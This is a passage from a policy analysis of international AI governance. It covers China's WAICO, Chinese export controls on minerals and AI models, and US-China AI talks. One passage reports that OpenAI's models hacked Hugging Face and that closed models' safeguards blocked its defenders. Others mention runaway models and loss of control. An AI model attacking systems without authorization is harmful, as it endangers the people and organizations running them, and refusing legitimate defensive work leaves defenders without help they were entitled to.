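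The United States, which has acquired most of the world's AI compute, is not a member of WAICO. Even if every other country joined, WAICO's members would hold only 28 percent of the compute acquired since 2022. Their actual share is probably much closer to China's 10 percent, because almost all of Europe is outside. None of the home governments of Nvidia, ASML and TSMC is a member, and China is very unlikely to let Taiwan, where TSMC is based, join as a state.

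WAICO therefore could not govern compute by itself. It has more influence over models, because China's laboratories make the best open-weight ones.

Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, and WAICO within about a month. Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Shanghai agreement. The two memberships are formally compatible, since Pax Silica's declaration is not binding and WAICO has announced no duties that would conflict with it. Kazakhstan can therefore seek both American investment and Chinese training.

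The State Department's draft letter in August was an attempt to stop this kind of hedging. The strength of such a warning depends on the benefits a government would lose by ignoring it. Pax Silica's certified trade routes may become valuable to a mineral exporter like Kazakhstan, but for now the country has little to lose by belonging to both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization.

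### How it differs from a supplier regime

WAICO has almost the opposite design to the Nuclear Suppliers Group:

| | Existing supplier regimes | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Mostly states that make or ship the good, if no member objects | Apparently any state that accepts the agreement |
| What members restrict | Exports on a common control list | Nothing announced |
| What members receive | A say in the rules and information about refused buyers | Training, shared technical standards and support for open-source AI |

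A supplier regime chooses its members carefully because they have to trust one another with sensitive information and a veto. WAICO can be far less selective because its members have not promised to withhold anything from anyone. Nuclear and missile suppliers have spent decades trying to keep sensitive goods from Pakistan and Iran, which are both founding members of WAICO. If WAICO drew up a control list for AI, some of the governments voting on it would be buyers that other members wanted to refuse.

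China has presumably learned from its own stalled application to the missile regime. In July 2026, a state could join WAICO by sending an ambassador to the Foreign Ministry. It is less clear whether later applicants will need the members' approval, or whether China would welcome an applicant it disliked.

Training is the most definite benefit. China has offered 5,000 places, or about 135 for each of the other 37 members if it divided them equally among those members only. That could matter a good deal to a small government with few AI specialists. If China also offers places to non-members, the training would help poorer countries but give them no reason to join.

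Much of what China can offer has the same limitation. Its best open-weight models are already free to non-members too. Chips would be a club good, but China has few to spare, as Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity showed. Until Chinese factories produce many more advanced chips, WAICO can give its members expertise and standards more easily than compute.

WAICO does not penalize states for staying out, but it attracted 38 members because it has required so little of them. Pax Silica grew quickly for the same reason. Membership in the two groups is some evidence of which governments want good relations with Beijing or Washington, but very little evidence of what any of them would give up for safety.

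### Outside the United Nations

WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is not part of the UN. When a journalist asked on 17 July how WAICO would relate to the UN's work on AI, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that China had always supported AI governance within the UN framework, and cited the General Assembly's resolution on capacity-building (Xinhua). He did not describe any formal link between the two or say which would take precedence if their work overlapped.

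UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The Foreign Ministry's account mentions his presence but does not quote any remarks. His attendance gave the new organization some respectability and suggests that he did not see it as an attack on the UN. His presence did not commit the UN's member states to anything, and most have not signed the agreement.

China had a practical reason to work outside the UN. In the General Assembly, the United States can lobby against a proposal or insist on weaker wording in return for consensus. In a new organization, China could begin with governments that already agreed with it. Naím recommended small groups for much the same reason. The eight states that signed at the end of July had to accept a finished text, as later members of the Proliferation Security Initiative did.

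A new organization may still give poorer countries more influence. Economic Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, argues that these countries are badly under-represented in AI governance and that existing arrangements are fragmented. The first complaint is fair, and WAICO could help with it if its African and Asian members set the agenda. It can't do much about fragmentation while the United States is telling its partners to stay away.

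### Development aid or Chinese influence

Officially, WAICO is a development organization. Xi called its creation "an important milestone in the history of AI development" and a response to the Global South (the world's developing countries), according to Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guo said in November that it would focus on practical cooperation with these countries and on building their capacity. *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета, describes a similar purpose, stopping the AI race from widening digital inequality.

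The membership fits this explanation, since most members have no frontier laboratory and many are poor. But founding governments supplied all these descriptions, and the organization has not yet done anything that would test them. A published budget would be better evidence, especially if it showed how much went to training and equipment in Africa and how much to conferences in Shanghai.

WAICO is also likely to increase Chinese influence. China proposed the organization, hosts it, and seems to handle the paperwork for new members. Technical standards could matter more. If members require AI systems to meet standards that Chinese products already satisfy, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell in those countries, and American companies may have to adapt their products. Lin said in July that China wanted to align members' development strategies, rules and technical standards, which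 goes well beyond training.

The development work can still be genuine. Governments often give aid partly to win friends and customers, and the recipients can benefit anyway. Host countries also commonly have some influence over the organizations they host, as the United States does over the World Bank in Washington. The difference is that the World Bank publishes its voting shares, so outsiders can see how much influence the United States has and argue about whether it is excessive.

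American policy may make China's offer more attractive. Indonesia and Brazil signed in July, and in November the United States began to require licences for exports of advanced chips to them. The requirement was probably not a punishment for joining WAICO, because it also applies to Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica. But a government that needs Washington's permission to buy chips has good reason to maintain ties with another supplier.

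### A possible route to safety rules

On the hopeful view, WAICO could eventually produce safety rules that China would follow. Its stated aims include the word "safe", and Chinese researchers at Tsinghua and Fudan universities have discussed using it for practical cooperation with the United States. Beijing would also find it easier to accept a rule from an organization in Shanghai than one written by the G7.

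If WAICO required developers to test models for dangerous hacking abilities before releasing their weights, and to hold back any model that failed, the rule would apply mainly to Chinese companies among its members, such as Moonshot and Zhipu. China could impose the rule on its own, but breaking a promise to 37 other governments would be more embarrassing than quietly changing a domestic regulation. Those governments could also ask to see the test results.

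The other members might not want such a rule, although their hospitals and banks are exposed to criminals who use open-weight models, and many have weak cyber defences. They depend on free Chinese models more than richer countries do, and would lose the most if China stopped releasing them. They might accept a delay of a few weeks for testing, but probably not a permanent ban on releasing the strongest models, unless China gave them another way to use those models, such as cheap access through an interface.

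Even a good rule would leave out the American laboratories, which have the most capable models. The United States seems very unlikely to join an organization that it has warned its partners against, but the two sides could use the same tests without its joining. The British and American institutes that examined Kimi K3 have published an account of what they measured, and WAICO could adopt similar tests as a technical standard. A government could then compare a Chinese model with an American one before letting its hospitals use either.

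## China's controls on minerals and AI technology

WAICO imposes no restrictions, but China itself restricts many exports. Chinese exporters need licences for minerals used in chips and magnets, and in October 2026 China proposed requiring licences for its most capable AI models too. China can therefore already withhold goods that other suppliers need, whether or not it ever joins a club for AI.

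### Two legal routes

China's Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020. It covers dual-use goods, arms, nuclear goods and anything else that affects China's security or its non-proliferation commitments. The Ministry of Commerce can require licences for listed items, put an unlisted item under temporary control for up to two years, and bar sales to particular foreign companies. Most of this resembles American law, but Article 48 also lets China take reciprocal measures against any country that abuses export controls to harm it. China can therefore use the law both to keep goods out of weapons programmes, which is the purpose of a supplier regime, and to withhold them from a fellow supplier as a reprisal.

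In practice the two purposes are hard to tell apart. On 5 August 2026 the ministry ordered stricter reviews of drones and drone parts bound for the United States. The order, reprinted in the August bulletin of 深圳市商务发展促进中心, cites national security and non-proliferation. But CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), from a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, quotes the ministry as calling that day's measures necessary retaliation. The measures responded to American restrictions on Chinese drones and other equipment, and to the blacklisting of 43 Chinese companies over forced labour. An American drone company could not learn from the order alone what might get the control lifted.

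The other legal route is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which is based on the Foreign Trade Law. It covers know-how, such as designs and manufacturing processes. Companies may not export a prohibited technology and need a licence to export a restricted one. In August 2020, while the United States was trying to force the sale of the video app TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave it a say over the sale. China's mineral controls use the Export Control Law, and its proposed AI controls use the catalogue.

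### From gallium to foreign-made goods

Gallium is used in radar and power chips, and germanium in fibre-optic cable and infrared lenses. China began to require export licences for both on 1 August 2023, days after Japan did the same for chip-making machines.

On 3 December 2024, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers and all dual-use exports to the American military. The United States had extended its own controls on chipmaking machines the day before. In January 2026, China banned dual-use exports to the Japanese military and to any other buyer whose purchases would strengthen that military. The law firm Han Kun (2026) describes the 2026 ban as another export control aimed at one named country.

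In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement also covers magnets made with them, which manufacturers use in car motors, drones and missiles. It applies to exports to every country, so European and Japanese buyers had to wait for licences because of a dispute between the United States and China.

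The October 2025 rules went furthest. From December, a company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. This closely resembled the American extraterritorial controls that China had condemned for years. Chinese officials would have examined applications case by case if the goods were for making advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses. China suspended the rules in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with the United States, before the licence requirement took effect.

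| Measure | Announced | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | July 2023 | In force |
| Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the American military | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | In force |
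| Rules on foreign-made goods with Chinese rare earths, and related controls | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Although China has suspended its 2024 ban, American buyers of gallium still need Chinese licences, as buyers elsewhere do, and the ministry can refuse or delay them.

China has meanwhile kept adding individual companies to its blacklist. In June 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list of Chinese military companies, China banned dual-use exports to ten American firms, some of them in rare earths, according to another CISTEC briefing (2026). Two days later, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM, 2026) published a notice on how it would handle tips from the public about smuggled minerals.

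### What the mineral controls achieved

The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China mined about 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the strongest magnets. China also produces nearly all the world's raw gallium and more than half of its refined germanium. Refining is harder to replace than mining. Few companies outside China have recent experience separating the heavier rare earths, and an American mine helps little if its ore has to go to China for processing.

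The controls quickly reduced supply. China's recorded exports of gallium and germanium fell to zero in August 2023, the first month of licensing, and its magnet exports in May 2025 were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week that month because it had run short of magnets.

In late May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences. In September it extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one. China issued its October rules within two weeks, and in the truce both governments suspended these latest measures.

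These two reversals are the best evidence that China's leverage works, but they were part of deals that also covered tariffs and farm goods, so it isn't possible to say how much the mineral controls contributed. Still, the United States had rarely withdrawn a technology control on China in exchange for anything, and it did so twice in the year its carmakers ran short of magnets.

More material got through the 2024 ban. Reuters reported in 2025 that American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico had jumped after the ban, although neither country mines much antimony. China has the same trouble with middlemen that the United States has with chips sent through Malaysia.

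China's hold on minerals is also likely to weaken the more China uses it. Asia Society's *rethinking the small yard high fence* predicts that the American government will end up spending hundreds of billions of dollars, over many years, to duplicate part of the mineral supply chain. Washington has become more willing to pay this since 2025. American refusals to sell chips to China have likewise pushed it to build its own chip industry.

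### The draft of 16 October 2026

China's leverage over AI itself is newer. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* described talks between officials and companies about possible controls soon after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue (商务部, 2026, Announcement No. 48). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

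The announcement itself gives only broad categories for AI: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The thresholds are in an annex, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through item by item. A model counts as restricted if it meets any one of these tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training;
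- it ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The annex also restricts designs for AI chips at 14 nanometres or below and the technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster. It sets separate criteria for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. According to the magazine 南风窗 (2026), an agent technology is restricted if, for example, it can coordinate at least 60 agents at once or use at least 200 outside tools, with minimum scores for accuracy. Ordinary commercial software may soon meet these criteria, and some may already.

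The ministry would ban some exports outright, including models trained on China's "core data" (its most sensitive legal category of data) and agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work.

What happens to a restricted model depends on how it leaves the country. The ministry's spokesperson explained on the day of the announcement that the test is whether the technology itself moves from China to a foreign country:

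| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| As weights that were already public | Outside the controls |
| As a new open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

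Some accounts are therefore wrong to call open-weight models exempt. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business news outlet Caixin (财新网), makes the same distinction between past and future releases. The spokesperson promised that companies would receive an automatic licence almost as soon as they applied, so for now the difference is small. But the licence requirement would give the ministry advance notice of each large release and a legal step at which it could later start to refuse. This matters for countries that keep Chinese open-weight models in reserve in case Washington cuts off access to American ones.

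南风窗 applies the draft's thresholds to real models and reports that Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. The weights of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are public, so the draft would hardly affect those versions. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, and Baidu would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's machines. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, also puts Kimi K3 and Qwen above the limit but notes that the ministry named no models.

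### Registration before the rules are final

The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The company must state the recipient, the country, the technology's purpose and its expected price. The requirement also covers exports already under way.

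Registration is not a licence, and the first companies completed it quickly. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so by 22 October. The news came from a social media account affiliated with state television, which had good reason to choose cases that went smoothly, but MiniMax also told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed registration for its own models.

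The rule on foreign owners seems to be a response to the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. China opened an investigation within two weeks and blocked the sale in April 2026. In 南风窗's view, the affair did much to shape the new controls. Under the rule, a company in the same position would have to tell the ministry before the sale.

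China also has a way to enforce rules on know-how that never passes through customs. Since 15 September 2026 the ministry has been able to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export control rules in a way that might endanger the country's industry or technology. According to the August bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, these bans have no maximum length, unlike others in the same regulation. An engineer who might send a file of weights abroad probably fears an exit ban more than a fine on the company, but a ban has no effect on a thief who is already outside China.

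The comment period on the draft closed on 15 November. Token Runner found no amended draft or final catalogue on the ministry's website on 28 October, and the controls on models remain a proposal.

### Two countries, one threshold

The figure of 10^26 operations comes from US policy. President Biden used it in an executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report their largest training runs, and BIS used it again in January 2025 for its control on closed model weights. Chinese officials have not publicly explained why they chose the same figure. Copying it would be consistent with China's past practice, since its missile and biological control lists closely follow those of regimes it never joined.

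| | American control of January 2025 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Alternative tests | None | 2 trillion parameters, or a top-ten ranking |
| New open-weight models | Outside the control | Automatic licence |
| Terms by country | Easier for certain allies, near-total refusal for states under an arms embargo | No tiers, but easier for some exports to WAICO members |
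| Status | Abandoned in May 2025 | Draft, with registration in force |

The Chinese draft is better designed in one respect, because its alternative tests catch models that a compute threshold alone would miss. Developers estimate training compute as roughly six times the number of parameters used for each token, or piece of text, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A model that has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is about an eighth of the compute threshold, but the parameter test still catches the model. The compute test catches a model half that size if it uses all of its 1 trillion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

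Parameters are also easier to check than training compute. Anyone who has the weights can count them, while usually only the developer knows how much compute was used. But a company can avoid a parameter threshold by keeping its model just below it, for example at 1.9 trillion parameters.

The top-ten test adjusts as the frontier advances, whereas a threshold set at a fixed number of operations becomes less effective as training methods improve. But the eleventh-ranked model in the world may be just as useful to a hacker as the tenth was a few months earlier. A developer whose model fell below the other two thresholds could wait for newer models to push it out of the top ten. If American companies took all ten places, the test would restrict no Chinese models.

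### The cost of a club against China

Any government that the United States asks to join a coalition against China has to consider that China could retaliate with its mineral controls. In Hagen and Schneider's model of climate clubs, retaliation makes small clubs harder to form. With AI, China can also choose which governments to retaliate against.

Suppose five countries agree to deny China chip-making machines, and each values the result at 3 units. China can inflict a loss of 10 on one of them by holding up rare earth shipments to it, and it picks the country most likely to give in. That country is then 7 worse off than if there were no club, so it leaves unless the others help. The five together gain 15, so they could share the loss of 10 and still be 5 ahead. If China could inflict the same loss on all five, the total would be 50 and sharing it would not keep the club together, but China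 would also lose most of its customers.

A club against China would therefore need mutual insurance, such as shared stockpiles or a promise to divide scarce supplies. Pax Silica is the obvious place for it because it covers minerals, but the grants it has planned so far are far too small. The Netherlands and Japan, whose chipmaking machines matter most, could reasonably ask for such a promise before tightening their export controls any further.

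This leverage does not stop every new control. According to the bulletin from Shenzhen, on 1 August 2026 Japan began to require case-by-case licences for about 20 kinds of equipment used to package advanced chips, seven months after China's order against Japan. In November the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, while China's heaviest mineral measures were only suspended. China seems to have more success against sweeping measures, like the rule on half-owned companies, than against narrower ones. That makes sense, because cutting off magnets is a self-damaging response to a modest regulation, and each use of the threat speeds up the search for other suppliers.

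China is vulnerable to the same kind of threat. Its laboratories still want American chips, and its factories depend on foreign machines and spare parts. If each side can seriously harm the other, neither can expect to dictate terms, and a club that includes both seems less far-fetched. But so far the two governments have used their leverage to trade one export control for another, and none of these exchanges has required a laboratory to test a model.

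### Could the lists become one?

On a more hopeful reading, China and the United States have already done part of a supplier regime's work by drawing up similar control lists, which use the same numerical threshold at least for large models.

Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) summarises the ministry's concern about AI that writes malicious code and gets past defences. The spokesperson added that "non-state actors" might obtain such tools. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would require licences for AI that helps to find software flaws. American officials had similar concerns about Mythos. The licence requirement also resembles the controls on intrusion software that caused trouble for members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, since defenders look for flaws too.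 The Chinese registration rule applies to sales and licensing of the technology, so it probably doesn't cover a researcher who reports a single flaw to a foreign company.

The registration form could also provide the information needed for a no-undercut rule, because it records the recipient, country and purpose of each deal. Neither government has offered to share such information, and a Chinese ministry would hesitate to tell the United States about Chinese companies' customers.

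Yuyuan Tantian (2026), the account affiliated with state television, suggests that China's rules could serve as a reference for other countries. It contrasts their "objective" thresholds with the Biden administration's tiers of countries and with Amodei's coalition of democracies. The thresholds do apply to every destination, but China has also issued orders that explicitly target the United States and Japan. The spokesperson also promised "more convenience and support" for exports that WAICO members need for training, shared technology and joint rule-making. That would be the organization's first real club good, and it would sort countries by membership, which the account criticises the United States for doing.

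A larger obstacle is that the lists protect economic advantage as well as safety. Twelve of the 40 technologies concern solar power, where China leads the world and there is no obvious danger to humanity. The spokesperson said the ministry would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. That test suits a government protecting an economic lead but not one trying to prevent catastrophe, because a method for attacking power grids is still dangerous after a better one appears. The American rule on H200 chips also mixes the two aims, since it includes protection for domestic customers.

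The United States also has no list to match, because it now deals with models through letters to individual companies. The Chinese draft gives an automatic licence for releasing weights that anyone can then download. This is where the draft is most permissive and where a safety regime would need to be strict.

The two governments could still start with the few items on the lists that neither sells much of. Tools built to write malicious code are the best candidate, because China already proposes to ban their export and the United States is unlikely to object to doing the same. An agreement on these tools would not affect trade in chips and general-purpose models. It would also show whether each government would deny a dangerous tool to a friendly state, such as Pakistan in China's case or Israel in that of the United States.

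## Talks between the United States and China as a club of two

The United States and China have held official talks on AI, on and off, since May 2024. Together they have most of the world's AI compute and the best models, so they are the smallest club that could cover nearly all frontier AI. So far they have agreed to talk, to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

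### What exists in writing

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. The two governments published separate accounts and no joint statement. According to the White House, the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. According to Beijing, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and said the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology.

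Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, and this time the two governments' accounts matched. Both governments said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by promising this, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. But the promise is still the only substantive limit on AI that both governments have put in writing.

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had made no formal announcement, although Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more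 specific, promising a protocol "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

Bessent's protocol is the closest either government has come to proposing a supplier regime for AI, because two producers would withhold something from third parties. It made no public progress. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody had signed anything as of 19 September.

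Later that month Xi paid a state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints what each government published afterwards, and the two texts are almost identical. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither mentions Bessent's protocol. However, they use different names for AI. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it AI throughout.

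Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety but reports no comments by Trump about AI.

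The next day Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This covers far more decisions than the Lima promise, but it is weaker in two ways. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in seconds is "involved" but has little control, and according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement.

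| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What exists in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about misuse, including by China | Objections to American restrictions | Separate accounts |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | The same | The same promise in both accounts |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Informal remarks about talks and a protocol | Agreement to hold a dialogue | A Chinese announcement |
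| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | The same, under another name | Nearly identical texts |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Guardrails, and humans in military decisions | AI under human control | Xi's remarks in the Chinese account |

### What two states could settle by themselves

Two governments can warn each other about accidents without anyone else's help. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. The AI channel does not yet define which incidents require a warning. Berkowitz found it unclear in September which ones would count. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

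The definition matters because some warnings would be unwise to send. If thieves stole model weights from a laboratory in California, China would be an obvious suspect. If an American model found a serious flaw in common software, telling Beijing before a fix was ready could help Chinese intelligence. The channel is most useful when a model attacks computers in the other country without its developer's permission, because the other government could otherwise mistake an accident for a deliberate attack.

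Even then, a channel helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel between technical agencies might work better, because their staff could get to know one another by handling minor incidents before a serious one.

The two governments could also agree on how to recognise a dangerous model. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover testing methods. Both countries have organisations that could do the testing. Tanner and colleagues report that the American testing centre, CAISI, has agreements to evaluate models from five companies before release, and that a Chinese government institute launched an international initiative in July to pool evaluation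 resources. Each country could run the same hacking test on its own models and compare results without handing over model weights.

Acting on test results would be harder. The American executive order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing, so Washington could promise to test its companies' models but has no settled procedure for blocking a model. China's draft controls would give new open-weight releases an automatic licence.

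A rule against releasing dangerous weights would also mostly restrict Chinese companies, because the leading American ones keep their best models closed. A fairer pact would restrict both releasing weights and selling access. For example, if a model exceeded an agreed level of hacking ability, Chinese companies would keep its weights private and American companies would sell access only to users they had checked.

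### What they would need others for

Such a pact would cover the most capable models, but it could not keep the rest of the world below a fixed level of capability for long. About 18 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022, equivalent to roughly 8 million H100s, has gone to other countries. Together those chips could complete 10^26 operations in about nine hours. They are scattered among many owners, and American cloud companies probably run a good share of them, which gives Washington some influence. But a few thousandths of them could finish a training run of that size within a few months.

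Any agreement on the supply of new chips needs more governments than the United States and China. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory used with them. If Washington and Beijing agreed to cap their compute, these companies' delivery records would be among the best evidence of whether both were complying. Beijing would not accept Taiwan's government as a party, though it might accept reports from the companies.

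China would like to buy more chip-making machines, so they are an obvious thing for the United States to offer in exchange for safety rules. But the Netherlands and Japan restricted their own exports at American request, and they would be angry if Washington traded away the controls without involving them. The United States could use its extraterritorial rules to keep the machines out of China, but it can't use them to make another government approve a sale.

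### The superpowers had less to lose

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote nuclear suppliers' rules together in London while remaining enemies, but they gave up less by agreeing than Washington and Beijing would. The Soviet Union had few nuclear sales to lose, whereas China and the United States both use AI to win customers and friends.

The London rules also did not limit either superpower's arsenal, whereas a pact on AI could limit its members' own models. Many people in AI expect the leader to gain a decisive advantage. An American quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the reasoning as "a winner-takes-all race". Rhodium Group traces disagreement about this advantage to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Some think it will give whoever achieves it first a lasting lead, while others expect its effects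 to arrive gradually.

Suppose each government gains 3 if both hold back a dangerous kind of model, loses 5 if it alone holds back, and gets 0 if both go ahead.

| What a government gets by going ahead alone | Loss from holding back alone | When holding back pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0, because a lead is worth little | 5 | If the other is more than 63 percent likely to comply |
| 6, because the winner takes all | 5 | Never |
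| 1, because the other notices early and resumes work | 1 | If the other is more than 33 percent likely to comply |

In the second row, even complete trust would not help, because a government would rather have 6 than 3. Early detection helps by reducing both the gain from cheating and the harm to the side that kept its word. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that two governments that believe a lead would be decisive need monitoring much more than goodwill.

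The table leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control of what it has built. If both governments took that risk seriously, going ahead alone would look much less attractive. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, sees some convergence between the two countries on this, since heads of frontier laboratories in both have begun to speak more openly about preparing for very advanced AI. But company leaders don't set policy, and before the September summit Trump wrote publicly that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

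### A cartel of two

Other countries might see a pact between the two leading producers as a cartel. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that safety measures should not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this partly as criticism of American chip controls. She also points out that a few rich companies can most easily afford the extensive testing that Anthropic and OpenAI want.

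Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, raised a more specific concern with the Council. OpenAI's models had hacked his company during the summer. When his staff tried to defend it with closed American models, the safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. A pact that kept the strongest open models off the market could therefore deny them to some defenders as well as to attackers.

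A cartel restricts supply to raise its members' profits. Restraint on dangerous models would also restrict supply and could easily raise somebody's profits, so it is reasonable to suspect a cartel. The two governments could reduce that suspicion by publishing their danger tests and letting any developer in the world qualify by passing them. They could also guarantee vetted defenders in other countries access to models withheld from the public, which would address Delangue's problem better than a general promise to share benefits.

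An incident channel is much less open to this charge, because it withholds no product from anyone. Its weakness is that a runaway model could just as easily damage hospitals in Kenya, and Kenya would hear about it only if the United States or China passed the warning on. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 member states, would be one place to settle how the two countries share such warnings. But Tanner and colleagues note that its current mandate provides for only one more session, in May 2027.

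### Promises that nobody can check

Critics can also say that neither government could verify the other's compliance, and this is true of what the two have promised so far. Satellites cannot detect whether a person or a program chose a target, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

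Some other promises, such as those about releasing model weights, would be easy to check, because releases are public and American researchers could test a new Chinese model within days. Sales of access are less visible, though a government could pose as a customer. Secret training and models that a laboratory uses only internally are the hardest to check, and would require inspectors or chips that report on their own use. A first agreement could therefore cover public releases and leave out secret training until the two sides had some experience of monitoring each other.

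Dario Amodei suggested a similar order to the Security Council, according to Roytburg. He wanted governments to begin with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and then a global alert system. Washington and Beijing started with the alert system. That is understandable, since a channel commits neither of them to any restraint, but for the same reason they will learn little from it about whether the other keeps its promises.

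### Safety as part of a trade deal

AI was seventh on China's list of eight outcomes from the September visit, which also included drug enforcement, two giant pandas for Atlanta and $30 billion of tariff cuts. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests for that visit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed about $60 billion of tariff cuts in Shenzhen and agreed to maintain the trade truce that was due to expire in January. Bessent has handled both trade and AI.

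The obvious risk is that one government gives up a safety rule in exchange for better terms on another issue, or stops answering warnings because of an unrelated dispute. China has suspended talks over other disputes before. It broke off climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island.

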